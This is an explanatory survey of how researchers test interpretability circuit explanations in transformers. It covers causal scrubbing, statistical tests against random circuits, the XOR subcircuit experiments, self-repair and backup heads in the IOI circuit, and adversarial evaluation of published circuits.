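1. The hypothesis gives "yes" for this input. Draw another input for which it also gives "yes", such as (8, 0, 4), to stand in for the original at D.
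2. For A, draw an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number is greater than 3, such as (4, 1, 9).
3. For B, draw an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the second number is greater than 3, such as (2, 1, 5).
4. Give A the 4 as its first number and fill its other two places from a random input. Give B the 1 as its second number and fill its other places from another random input.
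5. Compute C on a random input as well.
6. Let D combine the three results, and check whether the answer is still "yes".

The program repeats this many times and compares the average performance with the network's normal performance. If the hypothesis is right, the two should be about equal.

Mean ablation would miss many errors that this procedure catches. Suppose A really checks whether the first number is greater than 4. Replacing C with its mean leaves A with its real input of 5, so the answer stays right and the test doesn't reveal the error in the hypothesis. In the scrubbed run, A receives a 4 and outputs "no". B also outputs "no", so D gives the wrong answer.

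Scrubbing is also stricter because it draws many inputs in a single run. When researchers replace everything outside the circuit with values from one corrupted prompt, those values are still consistent with one another because they come from the same prompt. Scrubbing removes this consistency by using different random inputs for the irrelevant signals that reach different nodes.

Redwood Research first tried the method on a small transformer that classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They hypothesised that two attention heads check whether the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, and that a third head checks whether a closing parenthesis ever comes too early. They also hypothesised where each head gets its information. They scored the hypothesis on a scale where 100% is the network's normal loss and 0% is its loss with shuffled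 labels. The hypothesis about the three heads scored 88% when it also specified the first two heads' inputs, 84% when it specified the third head's inputs instead, and 72% when it specified both. Testing the full hypothesis mixed up to 51 inputs in one run.

The second test concerned induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence. If "Dursley" appeared earlier and the text now reads "Durs", the next token should be "ley". The usual account is that one head records which token came before each position, and a later head uses that record to find what followed the current token last time. In a two-layer model, this account recovered only 35%. The figure rose to 86% when Redwood Research revised the account so that the later head could match three consecutive tokens and receive information by several extra routes. The simple account had left those routes in the remainder, so here the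 test did find excluded signals that mattered.

A good score under scrubbing does not prove a hypothesis. The method can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and it can only make swaps for which the data contain a suitable input. Leaving parts out can also raise the score. The negative name mover heads in the IOI circuit work against the right answer, so a hypothesis that excludes them may seem to explain more of the performance than it does. Drawing the outputs of excluded heads from different inputs can raise the score too. If two excluded heads always make the same error as each other, either +1 or −1, their combined error has a size of 2 on every prompt, but when their outputs are drawn independently, the errors cancel half of the time.

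Few researchers took up causal scrubbing. Buck Shlegeris, one of its developers, later wrote in a comment that it is tedious to implement and makes explanations look bad because, in his view, they are unimpressive. He described the team's own results on IOI as mediocre, and said that causal scrubbing helped convince the team to stop working on interpretability. Other researchers have used it with more success on very small models. Its scores are also hard to interpret. A few months after publication, one of the developers said they were unsure whether scores such as 20% or 50% meant that an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right with some details missing.

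### Comparing a circuit with random ones

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues used random circuits as a reference to make a circuit's score easier to interpret, and turned claims about a circuit into five statistical tests. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that researchers assume is true until the data make it implausible. In some tests the null hypothesis describes a good circuit, so a circuit passes if the data do not reject the hypothesis. In the others it describes an unremarkable circuit, so a circuit passes only if the data reject it.

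| Test | Null hypothesis | To pass, the data must |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outperforms the network on 40% to 60% of inputs | Not reject it |
| Independence | With the circuit ablated, the remainder's scores are statistically unrelated to the intact network's scores | Not reject it |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge changes the circuit's score more than removing a useless edge does, in over 90% of comparisons | Not reject it for any edge |
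| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit in at most 90% of comparisons | Reject it |
| Partial necessity | Ablating the circuit does more harm than ablating a random circuit in at most 90% of comparisons | Reject it |

The independence test most directly checks whether the excluded components matter. If the circuit contains everything relevant to the task, the components left after ablating it should do no better on prompts where the full network does well than on prompts where it does poorly. The test measures how closely the remaining components' scores are related to the full network's, then shuffles one set of scores many times to see how often chance produces a relation as strong.

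The minimality test needs examples of useless edges, which nobody can identify in advance. Shi and colleagues therefore added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and recorded the change in score. They did this 10,000 times for the larger circuits. An edge of the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than most of these removals. For the sufficiency and partial necessity tests, they drew random paths from the input to the output until they had a circuit of the desired size, and made 100 such circuits for each comparison.

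They tested two circuits in Tracr models, where the mechanism is known by construction, and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. The Tracr circuits passed the first three tests, as they should. The others did much worse:

| Circuit | Share of inputs where it beats the network | Independence | Minimality | Partial necessity, against random circuits from the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
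| Induction | 3% (fails) | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| IOI | 24% (fails) | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Greater-Than | 7% (fails) | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Python documentation | 10% (fails) | Fails | Unclear | Fails |

The entry for Python documentation is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. The main results list the circuit as minimal, but according to the appendix, fewer than half of its edges have a significant effect. The researchers could remove about half of the 235 edges in the Greater-Than circuit, and about a fifth of the 963 edges in the IOI circuit, without making either circuit less faithful.

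All four circuits beat random ones on sufficiency. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than even random circuits that contained 90% of the network's edges. But this is a weak test. If a task depends on 50 particular edges, a random 90% of the network's edges includes all 50 only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). A circuit could therefore beat nearly all such random circuits while missing much of what the network uses.

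The independence results are more informative, because they suggest that the remainder of three of the four circuits still does something related to the task, though they don't show what. For example, the network and the remainder might both do slightly better when the right name is a common one, which would make their scores related even if the remainder couldn't tell who gave the drink to whom. The induction circuit's pass is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their test misses a real relation, and the induction data consisted of only 40 sequences.

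Ablating a circuit can do more harm than ablating the entire network, so this harm is a poor measure of the circuit's quality. Ablating the circuit alone was more harmful on IOI and Greater-Than when activations were replaced with values from corrupted prompts, but not when they were replaced with zeros. A possible explanation is that the components outside the circuit push the output towards the wrong answer. If the normal logit difference is 3.5, corrupting the whole network might bring it to 0, while corrupting only the circuit might let the other components push it to −1, further from the original.

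### Swapping halves between two inputs

Nobody can compare a circuit in a language model with all the alternatives. *Which Circuit Is It?*, a 2026 series of posts that includes *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, avoids this problem by using a network small enough to list every subcircuit. The network computes XOR and has two hidden layers of two neurons each. The researchers trained it on the four possible inputs with random noise added, then tested each subcircuit by itself. They first grouped the subcircuits by which neurons they keep, and represented each group by the subcircuit with the most connections.

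As Méloux and colleagues had found in similar networks, several subcircuits gave the right answer for all four inputs. Comparing outputs could not distinguish two of the best, #34 and #44. When the researchers added noise to the inputs, #34 agreed with the full network slightly more often than #44, but not by a meaningful margin. Both subcircuits also did well on inputs far from the training data, such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1).

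More output tests might not have helped. When the researchers trained the same kind of network with almost no noise, the leading subcircuits were #44 and #47. Subcircuit #44 performed better under noise, but #47 performed better on distant inputs, so the choice between them depended on the test.

They then changed the values of single neurons. If the neuron was in the subcircuit, they made the same change in the full network and the subcircuit and compared the effects. With values from the neuron's normal range, #34 followed the full network a little more closely than #44. If the neuron was outside the subcircuit, they changed it only in the full network, whose output should stay the same. Normal values had little effect on the output, so both candidates passed easily.

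The most decisive test treated the subcircuit as one half of the network and the remainder as the other. The researchers ran the network on a clean and a corrupted input, for example (0, 1), where the answer is 1, and (0, 0), where it is 0. They then transplanted one half's activations from one run into the other and checked whether the clean answer appeared. This gives four scores:

| Score | Transplant | A good circuit |
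|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Clean circuit into the corrupted run | Restores the clean answer |
| Necessity | Corrupted circuit into the clean run | Removes the clean answer |
| Completeness | Clean remainder into the corrupted run | Does not let the clean answer return |
| Independence | Corrupted remainder into the clean run | Keeps the clean answer |

Several subcircuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but only #34 had the highest completeness score. It also had the highest independence score. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* concludes that the effect of the excluded components determined which subcircuit was best.

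In the table, sufficiency and independence both combine a clean circuit with a corrupted remainder, and necessity and completeness both do the reverse. The scores within each pair can still differ because patching fixes the values of one half and lets the other half recompute. Suppose the circuit contains a neuron R in the second layer, and R also receives a signal from an excluded neuron S in the first. The sufficiency test fixes R at its value from the clean run of the full network, which S helped to produce, so corrupting S can't affect R. The independence test fixes S at its corrupted value and lets R recompute, so any dependence on S shows up.

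If this explanation is right, a sufficiency test is easy to pass because it gives the circuit results that the rest of the network computed. The same would be true of denoising a circuit in a language model. To test whether the excluded components matter, researchers should therefore patch those components and let the circuit's activations change in response.

The four scores did not fully determine which connections belong inside the boundary. Subcircuit #34 is a set of neurons, and there are several ways to choose the connections between them. The best of these versions all had the same scores, even though some contain connections that others lack. The evidence also comes from only one network and four inputs, so it is a weak basis for predicting how often the scores would identify a single best candidate in a larger network.

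Another weakness of swapping, shared with resampling, is that the combined activation may never occur in a real run, even though each half comes from one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* illustrates this geometrically. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and its normal values fill a disc of radius r around zero. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both normal. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. Enough swaps will likewise produce points outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

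### Pushing the remainder to extreme values

The XOR series also set neurons to values well outside their normal range. Doing this inside the circuit did little to distinguish the subcircuits, because most of them responded as the full network did. This is probably because the network's activation function, tanh, flattens out for large inputs, so very different circuits give the same response. Doing it outside the circuit changed the full network's output so much that every subcircuit, including #34, failed to match it.

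They concluded that the boundary "leaks". They argue that a circuit explanation assumes the excluded nodes form a stable, inert background, and that the experiment shows they do not. They compare drawing the boundary to choosing where a physical system ends and its environment begins, and argue that an explanation's faithfulness depends on where one draws it.

The experiment does show that the excluded neurons are connected to the output, but circuit explanations don't normally deny this. Suppose an excluded neuron usually sends a signal between −0.1 and 0.1, which the network adds to a logit difference of 3. The signal can't change the answer on any normal input, so an explanation that omits it loses almost nothing. Yet a researcher can reverse the answer by setting the signal to −10. Even if the connection were a hundred times weaker, a value of −1,000 would have the same effect, unless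 a later layer limited it.

Almost any explanation smaller than the whole network would fail such a test, so failure doesn't help decide where the boundary belongs. The researchers may also have used values that no input could produce, since a tanh neuron's output always lies between −1 and 1. The test resembles Redwood Research's example of inserting an enormous number, and it refutes only the claim that the network makes no use of the excluded parts.

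Some uses of a circuit depend on whether the explanation holds when activations leave their normal range. An engineer who plans to control a model by amplifying its activations needs to know what happens there, and researchers sometimes multiply activations by as much as 15. Someone who relies on a circuit for safety may also worry that unusual inputs could drive excluded neurons to values the original prompts never produced. In both cases, the explanation has to cover more than the prompts used to find it, and failure under extreme values counts against it to the extent that those values could occur.

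Using moderate values does not guarantee that an intervention reveals the normal mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could become active when an intervention changed the model's internal state. Liu and Chen then looked for interventions that gave the expected answer only because of a hidden pathway. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", these misleading interventions tended to be closer to normal activations, at the point of intervention, than the genuine ones were. A measure of distance from the nearest normal activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying them, where 0.5 is chance.

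A test further along the network worked better. Liu and Chen repeated each intervention while holding the later MLP neurons within the ranges they have in normal runs with the same answer. They then measured how much of the decision disappeared:

HPC = max(0, s · (LD − LD′)) / typical |LD|,

where HPC stands for hidden-pathway contribution, LD is the logit difference after the intervention, LD′ is the logit difference with the later neurons held in range, and s is +1 or −1 according to the sign of LD. If an intervention gives a logit difference of 4, the restriction lowers it to 1, and the typical size is 3, then HPC is (4 − 1)/3 = 1. Abnormal activity has then contributed as much as the whole of a typical decision.

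In the models without added pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions had an HPC above 1. But when Liu and Chen searched for an intervention while excluding the directions that normally carry the answer, about 30% of the successes on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B had an HPC above 1. The low figure for standard interventions is reassuring but not conclusive, because the cutoff can miss misleading successes. In models with planted pathways, it caught 80–94% of them when individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal. The test also doesn't cover hidden pathways that run through attention heads.

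When an extreme change outside the circuit alters the answer, as in the XOR result, a researcher could repeat the change while holding the later neurons in their normal ranges. If the effect disappears, it depended on states the network never enters in ordinary use. If it remains, the excluded component could influence the answer by a normal route, and it would be worth checking whether it does so on any realistic input.

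### Rounding errors and the boundary

The series argues that extreme interventions have a practical counterpart in hardware. Suppose a circuit makes a language model refuse harmful requests. If the circuit's boundary leaks, a GPU error at a node outside it could change those refusals. Hardware can also affect a model through ordinary rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on the number and type of GPUs and on how many prompts they process together. In one case the series cites, changing only the hardware set-up altered a reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9%. The series calls this an uncontrolled intervention outside the circuit.

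Rounding is a poor analogy for the XOR experiment. It affects every calculation, including those inside the circuit, so a change in the output does not show that anything crossed the circuit's boundary. Rounding also usually changes an activation by only a tiny amount, so the normal-range test is the closer comparison. In that test, changes outside the circuit had little effect.

A small numerical change anywhere in a reasoning model can lead to a very different answer, so a large difference in answers does not by itself implicate the circuit boundary. If the two most likely next tokens have logits of 5.000 and 4.999, a change of 0.002 can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of its reasoning may diverge. To show that the boundary was at fault, a researcher would have to add errors of the same size only inside the circuit, then only outside it,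 and compare how often the answer changes.

A real hardware fault is a better match for the extreme test, because flipping a single bit in a number's exponent can turn a small activation into a huge one. An engineer who wants refusals to survive such faults can't assume that the circuit is isolated. But this concerns fault tolerance, and an accurate account of how the network normally refuses could still leave out the faulty node.

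### What the tests can rule out

The tests differ in what a failure refutes and in what a pass leaves open:

| What happens to the remainder | A failure refutes the claim that | A pass does not rule out that |
|---|---|---|
| Held at zero or its mean | The circuit can do the task with only those constants around it | The circuit needs the constants, or the researcher has misdescribed its parts |
| Resampled by causal scrubbing | The hypothesis names all the information the network relies on | The network uses a different feature that always accompanies the named one, or excluded parts work against the answer |
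| Ablated, with its scores compared with the network's (independence) | The remainder's performance is unrelated to the network's | The relation was too weak for the data to reveal |
| Swapped between two inputs | The remainder has no part in deciding between them | The remainder supplies something that both inputs share |
| Pushed to extreme values | The circuit is isolated from the remainder | Other values, or changes to several components at once, would alter the answer |

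The resampling and swapping tests are the most relevant to the usual claim, that a circuit explains a behaviour on a given kind of prompt. They are most informative when the researcher changes the excluded components and lets the circuit recompute. Even then, changing excluded components one at a time can miss one that matters if another takes over its function.

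## Can a component that looks idle belong to the mechanism?

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name mover heads while checking whether they had missed any ordinary ones. They ablated all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads write the answer to the output. When they repeated their search with the name movers ablated, they found other heads that now wrote the right name, and they classed the eight strongest as backups. Before the ablation, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two attended to both names equally, and two favoured the subject, "John".

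When one component is ablated, others tend to make up for its loss. This self-repair can hide both kinds of head from a search that ablates one head at a time. It also raises the question of whether a head that matters only after another has failed is part of how the network does the task.

### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, can't be the whole explanation for self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected it was the cause because it rewards networks that can cope without the missing parts. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout.

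They measured each layer's importance in two ways, on 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of information. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 raise the answer's logit more, and later MLP blocks that normally lowered it did so less. In the middle layers, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit.

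Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary training text, in several families of models:

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in later layers. It was incomplete on average but varied so much between tokens that ablating a head sometimes improved the prediction.

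Some of this repair involves no backup component. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's size. Ablating a head that agrees with the rest of the stream leaves a smaller stream and a smaller factor S′, which enlarges everything the other parts have written:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE,

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so rescaling alone has repaired 0.19 of the 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. Another part comes from a few MLP neurons, different ones for different prompts, that normally write against the head's output and do so less when it disappears.

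### AND gates and OR gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) treat the connections into a node as logic gates to explain why standard searches miss redundant parts. In their toy network, two heads each send a signal to a node, and ablation sets a signal to zero. If x is the sum of the signals, an AND gate outputs ReLU(x − 1), an OR gate outputs 1 − ReLU(1 − x), and an ADDER gate outputs x, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Both signals are 1, except in the ADDER gate, where they are 1 and 1.5.

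| Gate | Output with both signals | With one | With neither | Inputs that noising finds | Inputs that denoising finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | Both | Neither |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | Neither | Both |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | Both | Both |

Noising finds an input if the output changes between the first two columns of numbers, and denoising finds it if the output changes between the last two.

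The table assumes that the researcher tests each input separately. ACDC, which uses noising, keeps its earlier deletions in place as it searches, so it finds only one input to an OR gate. Deleting the first input changes nothing, but once it is gone, the second is necessary. The order of the search determines which input ACDC keeps. EAP finds neither input because it scores each one with the other still in place. Conmy and colleagues reported in 2023 that none of the three search programs they tested recovered both inputs to an OR gate.

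Chen and colleagues show that the smallest faithful circuit needs every input to its AND and ADDER gates but only one input to each OR gate, so a search for it has a reason to leave out the other OR inputs. The smallest circuit whose ablation destroys the behaviour instead needs every input to its OR and ADDER gates but only one input to each AND gate. The choice of which OR input to keep is arbitrary, which is one reason repeated searches give different circuits, even without a penalty on overlap.

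To find all the inputs, Chen and colleagues minimise the sum of two distances:

D(clean output, output with only the remainder corrupted) + D(corrupted output, output with only the circuit corrupted).

The first distance is large if the circuit lacks an input to an AND gate, because the gate then fails. The second is large if the circuit lacks an input to an OR gate, because the missing input still carries the answer when the circuit is corrupted. In ACDC, for example, the program adds the increases in the two distances and deletes an edge if the total is below the threshold.

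On IOI, Greater-Than and grammatical agreement, ablating these combined circuits did more damage than ablating circuits of the same size found by noising alone. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. For 1,000-edge IOI circuits found by Edge Pruning, two runs disagreed on about 90 fewer edges on average. With ACDC and Edge Pruning, the combined circuits were about as faithful as those from noising alone. This fits the theory, because one input to each OR gate is enough for a faithful circuit.

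Comparing the noising and denoising circuits also sorts the edges by gate. Edges that appear only in the noising circuit belong to AND gates, edges that appear only in the denoising circuit belong to OR gates, and edges that appear in both belong to ADDER gates. In the IOI circuit, OR gates nearly always joined heads with the same role, such as several S-inhibition heads that feed one backup name mover, while AND gates usually joined heads with different roles. But the labels depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, it includes many ADDER edges that the denoising circuit lacks, and these look like AND edges. Chen and colleagues therefore made the two circuits equal in size, which reduces the problem but is itself a choice about where to cut off each circuit.

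OR gates also don't cover every kind of backup. Both inputs to an OR gate send signals in the normal run, so denoising can restore them. If a head writes almost nothing until another head fails, its normal output contains no signal to restore, so neither noising nor denoising alone will find it.

### Conditional co-ablation

The method in *Conditional Co-Ablation* looks for such heads by ablating each candidate twice, once in the intact network and once after removing a primary set S that the researcher already knows about. Let z be the network's logits, with a subscript for whatever has been ablated. The two effects of a candidate u are

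δ(u) = z − z_u and δ(u | S) = z_S − z_{S and u},

and its score is the growth in the size of the effect:

score(u) = E[δ(u | S)] − E[δ(u)].

The size E of a change v in the logits is the average over prompts of Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)², where pᵢ is the probability the intact network assigns to token i and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Changes to the logits of likely tokens therefore have more weight, and adding the same amount to every logit does not affect E. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, even if it is very important in each.

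A short proof shows why the second condition is necessary. Suppose the logits are

z = base + [q + (1 − q)·b]·w,

where q is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is absent, b is the backup's activation, and w is the change to the logits that produces the right answer. An irrelevant part n does not appear in the formula. Both b and n normally have an activation of 1.

1. In the intact network, q = 1, so the bracket equals 1 whatever b is. Ablating b has no effect, and the gradient with respect to b, (1 − q)·w, is zero. The same is true of n.
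2. Any score based on a part's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect must therefore give b and n the same value.
3. After the primary set is removed, q = 0 and the bracket equals b. The output is still right because b = 1. Ablating b now removes w from the output, while ablating n still changes nothing.

The difference between the two conditions is due to interactions. For two components, u and s, the interaction is the damage from ablating both, minus the damage from ablating each alone:

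I(u, s) = δ(u and s) − δ(u) − δ(s).

Suppose a network has a logit difference of 3. Ablating the name mover s lowers it to 2.8, ablating the backup u leaves it at 3, and ablating both lowers it to 1. The separate effects are 0.2 and 0, the joint effect is 2, and the interaction is 2 − 0.2 − 0 = 1.8. Once s has gone, ablating u lowers the logit difference from 2.8 to 1, which is also 1.8. In general, with one primary component,

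δ(u | s) = δ(u) + I(u, s).

With three primary heads, the change in u's effect is the sum of its three interactions with single heads, its three interactions with pairs, and its interaction with all three together. Ablating u in the two conditions gives this sum without calculating the seven terms individually. But the score measures only the growth in the size of the effect, so a head whose effect went from −1 to +1 would score zero even though its role had reversed.

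### Finding the backups in the IOI circuit

In GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers lowered the IOI logit difference by only 0.28 from 2.57. Removing the eight backups lowered it by 0.30, and removing all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30, about twice the 0.67 total from removing each head alone. The researchers then ranked the other 141 heads by several methods and measured how well each ranking picked out the eight backups, using the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head.

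| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Best gradient-based score from the intact network | 0.665 |
| Size of the effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in the effect after removing the name movers | 0.941 |
| Growth after removing matched wrong heads | About 0.40 |
| How closely a head's activity tracks the name movers', intact network | 0.93 |

For the wrong heads, the researchers chose 16 sets of three from 5,000 random sets, taking those that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. Removing these did not reveal the backups, so the result depends on which heads are removed and not just on the amount of damage. Finding the backups this way requires knowing at least part of the primary set in advance, although removing a single name mover was enough for an AUC of 0.94.

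The last row limits what the proof implies about real networks. The proof covers only scores based on a part's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect. A score that compares heads with one another can detect that the backups' outputs rise and fall with those of the name movers in the intact network. Despite its high AUC, the method ranked only four of the eight backups among its top eight heads.

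The heads it selected take part in the repair. After removing the name movers, the researchers froze the top eight of these heads at their normal outputs to keep them from responding, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.90. Freezing the eight known backups lowered it by 0.57, and freezing random heads lowered it by 0.27.

They also measured incompleteness as the gap between how much the network and the circuit each lose when the name movers are removed. It was 0.47 for the circuit without backups and 0.24 after they added the top eight heads, below the 0.30 for Wang and colleagues' published circuit. But adding the eight heads with the largest effects after removal lowered it to 0.18, although only one of them was a known backup. A circuit can therefore match the network's response to damage without containing the heads that produce it.

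### Do backups switch on?

The word "backup" suggests a part that is off until something fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that parts which seem to compensate follow the same rule before and after an ablation. They studied four language models that judge whether statements are true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers varied this signal by a dose λ, where +1 is its normal value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the value for the opposite verdict. They then measured how much each later part contributed to the right verdict, and fitted a straight line:

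contribution = own + γλ.

A part with a negative γ is a counterweight. If own is 0.5 and γ is −1, the part contributes −0.5 in the normal run and +0.5 when λ is 0. A researcher running an ablation study would conclude that the part had started to compensate, although its response to the signal had never changed. Of the 81 parts tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two doses in between, whereas a part that switched on at a threshold would produce a bend. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

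*Conditional Co-Ablation* provides independent evidence that the backups respond gradually. When the name movers were weakened by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the size of the known backups' outputs rose by an average of 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%. The increase is almost linear, although an average over eight heads could hide a threshold in one of them. The backups were also active before the name movers were weakened. Together they directly added 0.57 to the normal logit difference, compared with 2.52 from the name movers, and their contribution rose to 1.68 when the name movers were gone. These heads only approximate the perfectly dormant backup in the proof, which is an extreme case.

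Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much of the repair comes from heads that normally suppress the answer and how much comes from other components that respond to damage. When they ablated ten heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression supplied 0.32 of this, the other components supplied 0.51, and rescaling supplied the rest.

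How fully a model compensates for an ablation changes with its size. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models after ablations that removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The 410-million-parameter model restored about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost, while in the 12-billion-parameter model about 0.38 of the loss remained. One reason is that the small model normally suppresses the answer by 1.1 logits and the large one by only 0.2, so the large model has less suppression to remove. Backups found in a small model are therefore weak evidence that a larger one has equally effective backups.

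### The actual run or its robustness?

The case for including backups is that an explanation should cover what happens when part of the mechanism fails. Someone who knew only about the name movers would expect the behaviour to disappear without them, but about 89% of the logit difference survives. This matters to anyone who tries to remove an unwanted behaviour by disabling the circuit behind it. Parts also fail outside interpretability experiments. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in the smallest Pythia model to four bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. They deliberately made the rounding crude, so the size of the effect is not typical of deployed models, but the result shows that self-repair can happen without deleting a head.

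The argument against including an idle component is that a part which does nothing in a run can't help to explain that run's output. A spare wheel explains how a car could get home after a puncture, but not how it moves when no tyre is flat. McGrath and colleagues note that the Hydra effect protects a model against layer ablations that never happen in use. On this view, a researcher who adds backups to the circuit is describing a network that the experiment created. Different failures also activate different backups, so a circuit that included every part that might matter after some failure could grow to include most of the network.

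Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different questions. One can ask how the network produced "Mary" on this prompt, or why it would still have produced "Mary" if the name movers had failed. A completely dormant head belongs only in the answer to the second question. A suppressing head belongs in the answer to the first as well, because it lowers the logit in the normal run, even though ablation makes it look like a helper. When both inputs to an OR gate are active, they also belong in the first answer, although the network needs only one. Wang and colleagues also want an explanation to include both inputs.

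Ablating parts of the intact network does not show which parts belong in an account of the actual run. By that test, the name movers and the backups are almost equally important, with losses of 0.28 and 0.30, although the name movers directly contribute more than four times as much to the answer. If a small loss were enough to exclude a part, the name movers would be excluded too. McGrath and colleagues suggest using theories of actual causation, which try to identify what caused an outcome in a particular case. Suppose two people throw stones at a window, and the first stone breaks it just before the second would have. The first throw caused the break, even though the window would have broken without it. Similarly, a name mover can be a cause of the answer even if a backup would otherwise have supplied it.

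In GPT-2 small, the backup heads play a minor part in the normal run and a major one after the name movers fail. An account of the normal run can therefore include them with a small weight or omit them as an approximation. An account of robustness has to include them and specify the failure. For example, researchers can test the claim that these eight heads preserve most of the answer when the three name movers fail. The statement that 26 heads perform IOI combines this claim with one about the normal run. Wang and colleagues' criteria also combine the two, since faithfulness concerns the undamaged network, while completeness and minimality also concern damaged ones.

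## Does a cut hold on other inputs and other samples of data?

Researchers usually test a circuit on the same kind of prompts they used to find it. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) notes that only a few studies had tested circuits on prompts in another format, and that most of those tests were limited. But an explanation of how GPT-2 small performs IOI should also cover sentences not used in the search, and a second team with its own prompts should be able to find roughly the same circuit.

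A researcher can score the same circuit on new inputs, repeat the search on a new sample of similar prompts, or repeat the search after changing the wording or template. A circuit may pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, a search that always returns the same single edge is repeatable, but that edge may explain very little.

### The worst inputs for a fixed circuit

High average agreement between a circuit and the full network can hide failures on rare inputs. Under mean ablation, the IOI circuit found by hand fails to reproduce most of GPT-2 small's mistakes. This barely lowers its overall agreement with the network because the mistakes are rare. In a set of 42,584 prompts that Zhang and colleagues used, the network preferred the wrong name on only 463 (about 1.1%).

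Miller and colleagues had already found that IOI scores vary widely between prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the inputs on which a circuit's predictions differ most from the full network's. They tested published circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and completing Python documentation. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, making a million pairs. For each pair, they replaced the activations outside the circuit with those from the corrupted prompt, then computed the KL divergence between the network's predictions and the circuit's.

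If the network is certain of its answer, a divergence of D means that the circuit gives that answer a probability of e^(−D). A divergence of 0.59 therefore means 55%, and one of 5.15 means 0.6%. In the "matched" columns below, the corrupted prompt keeps details of the clean prompt, such as the place and object in IOI, as it did when researchers found the circuits. In the "mixed" columns, any corrupted prompt can be paired with any clean one.

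| Circuit | Matched: mean | 99th percentile | Largest | Mixed: mean | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The IOI and documentation circuits fail on ordinary inputs. In the worst matched IOI case that the paper lists, the input describes Stephen and Jacob having fun at a house and ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to". The network's top prediction is "Stephen", but the circuit's is "Jacob", by more than six logits over its second prediction. The Greater-Than circuit is much more robust. Even in its ten worst mixed pairs, its top prediction matches the network's.

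The mixed results are harder to interpret. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend mixing by arguing that nothing in the accepted explanation of IOI depends on the place or the object. But the KL divergence covers every possible next token, and in the worst mixed case the circuit's top prediction is "them", so the score partly reflects something other than the choice between two names. The matched failures are stronger evidence against the circuit because there it predicts the wrong name.

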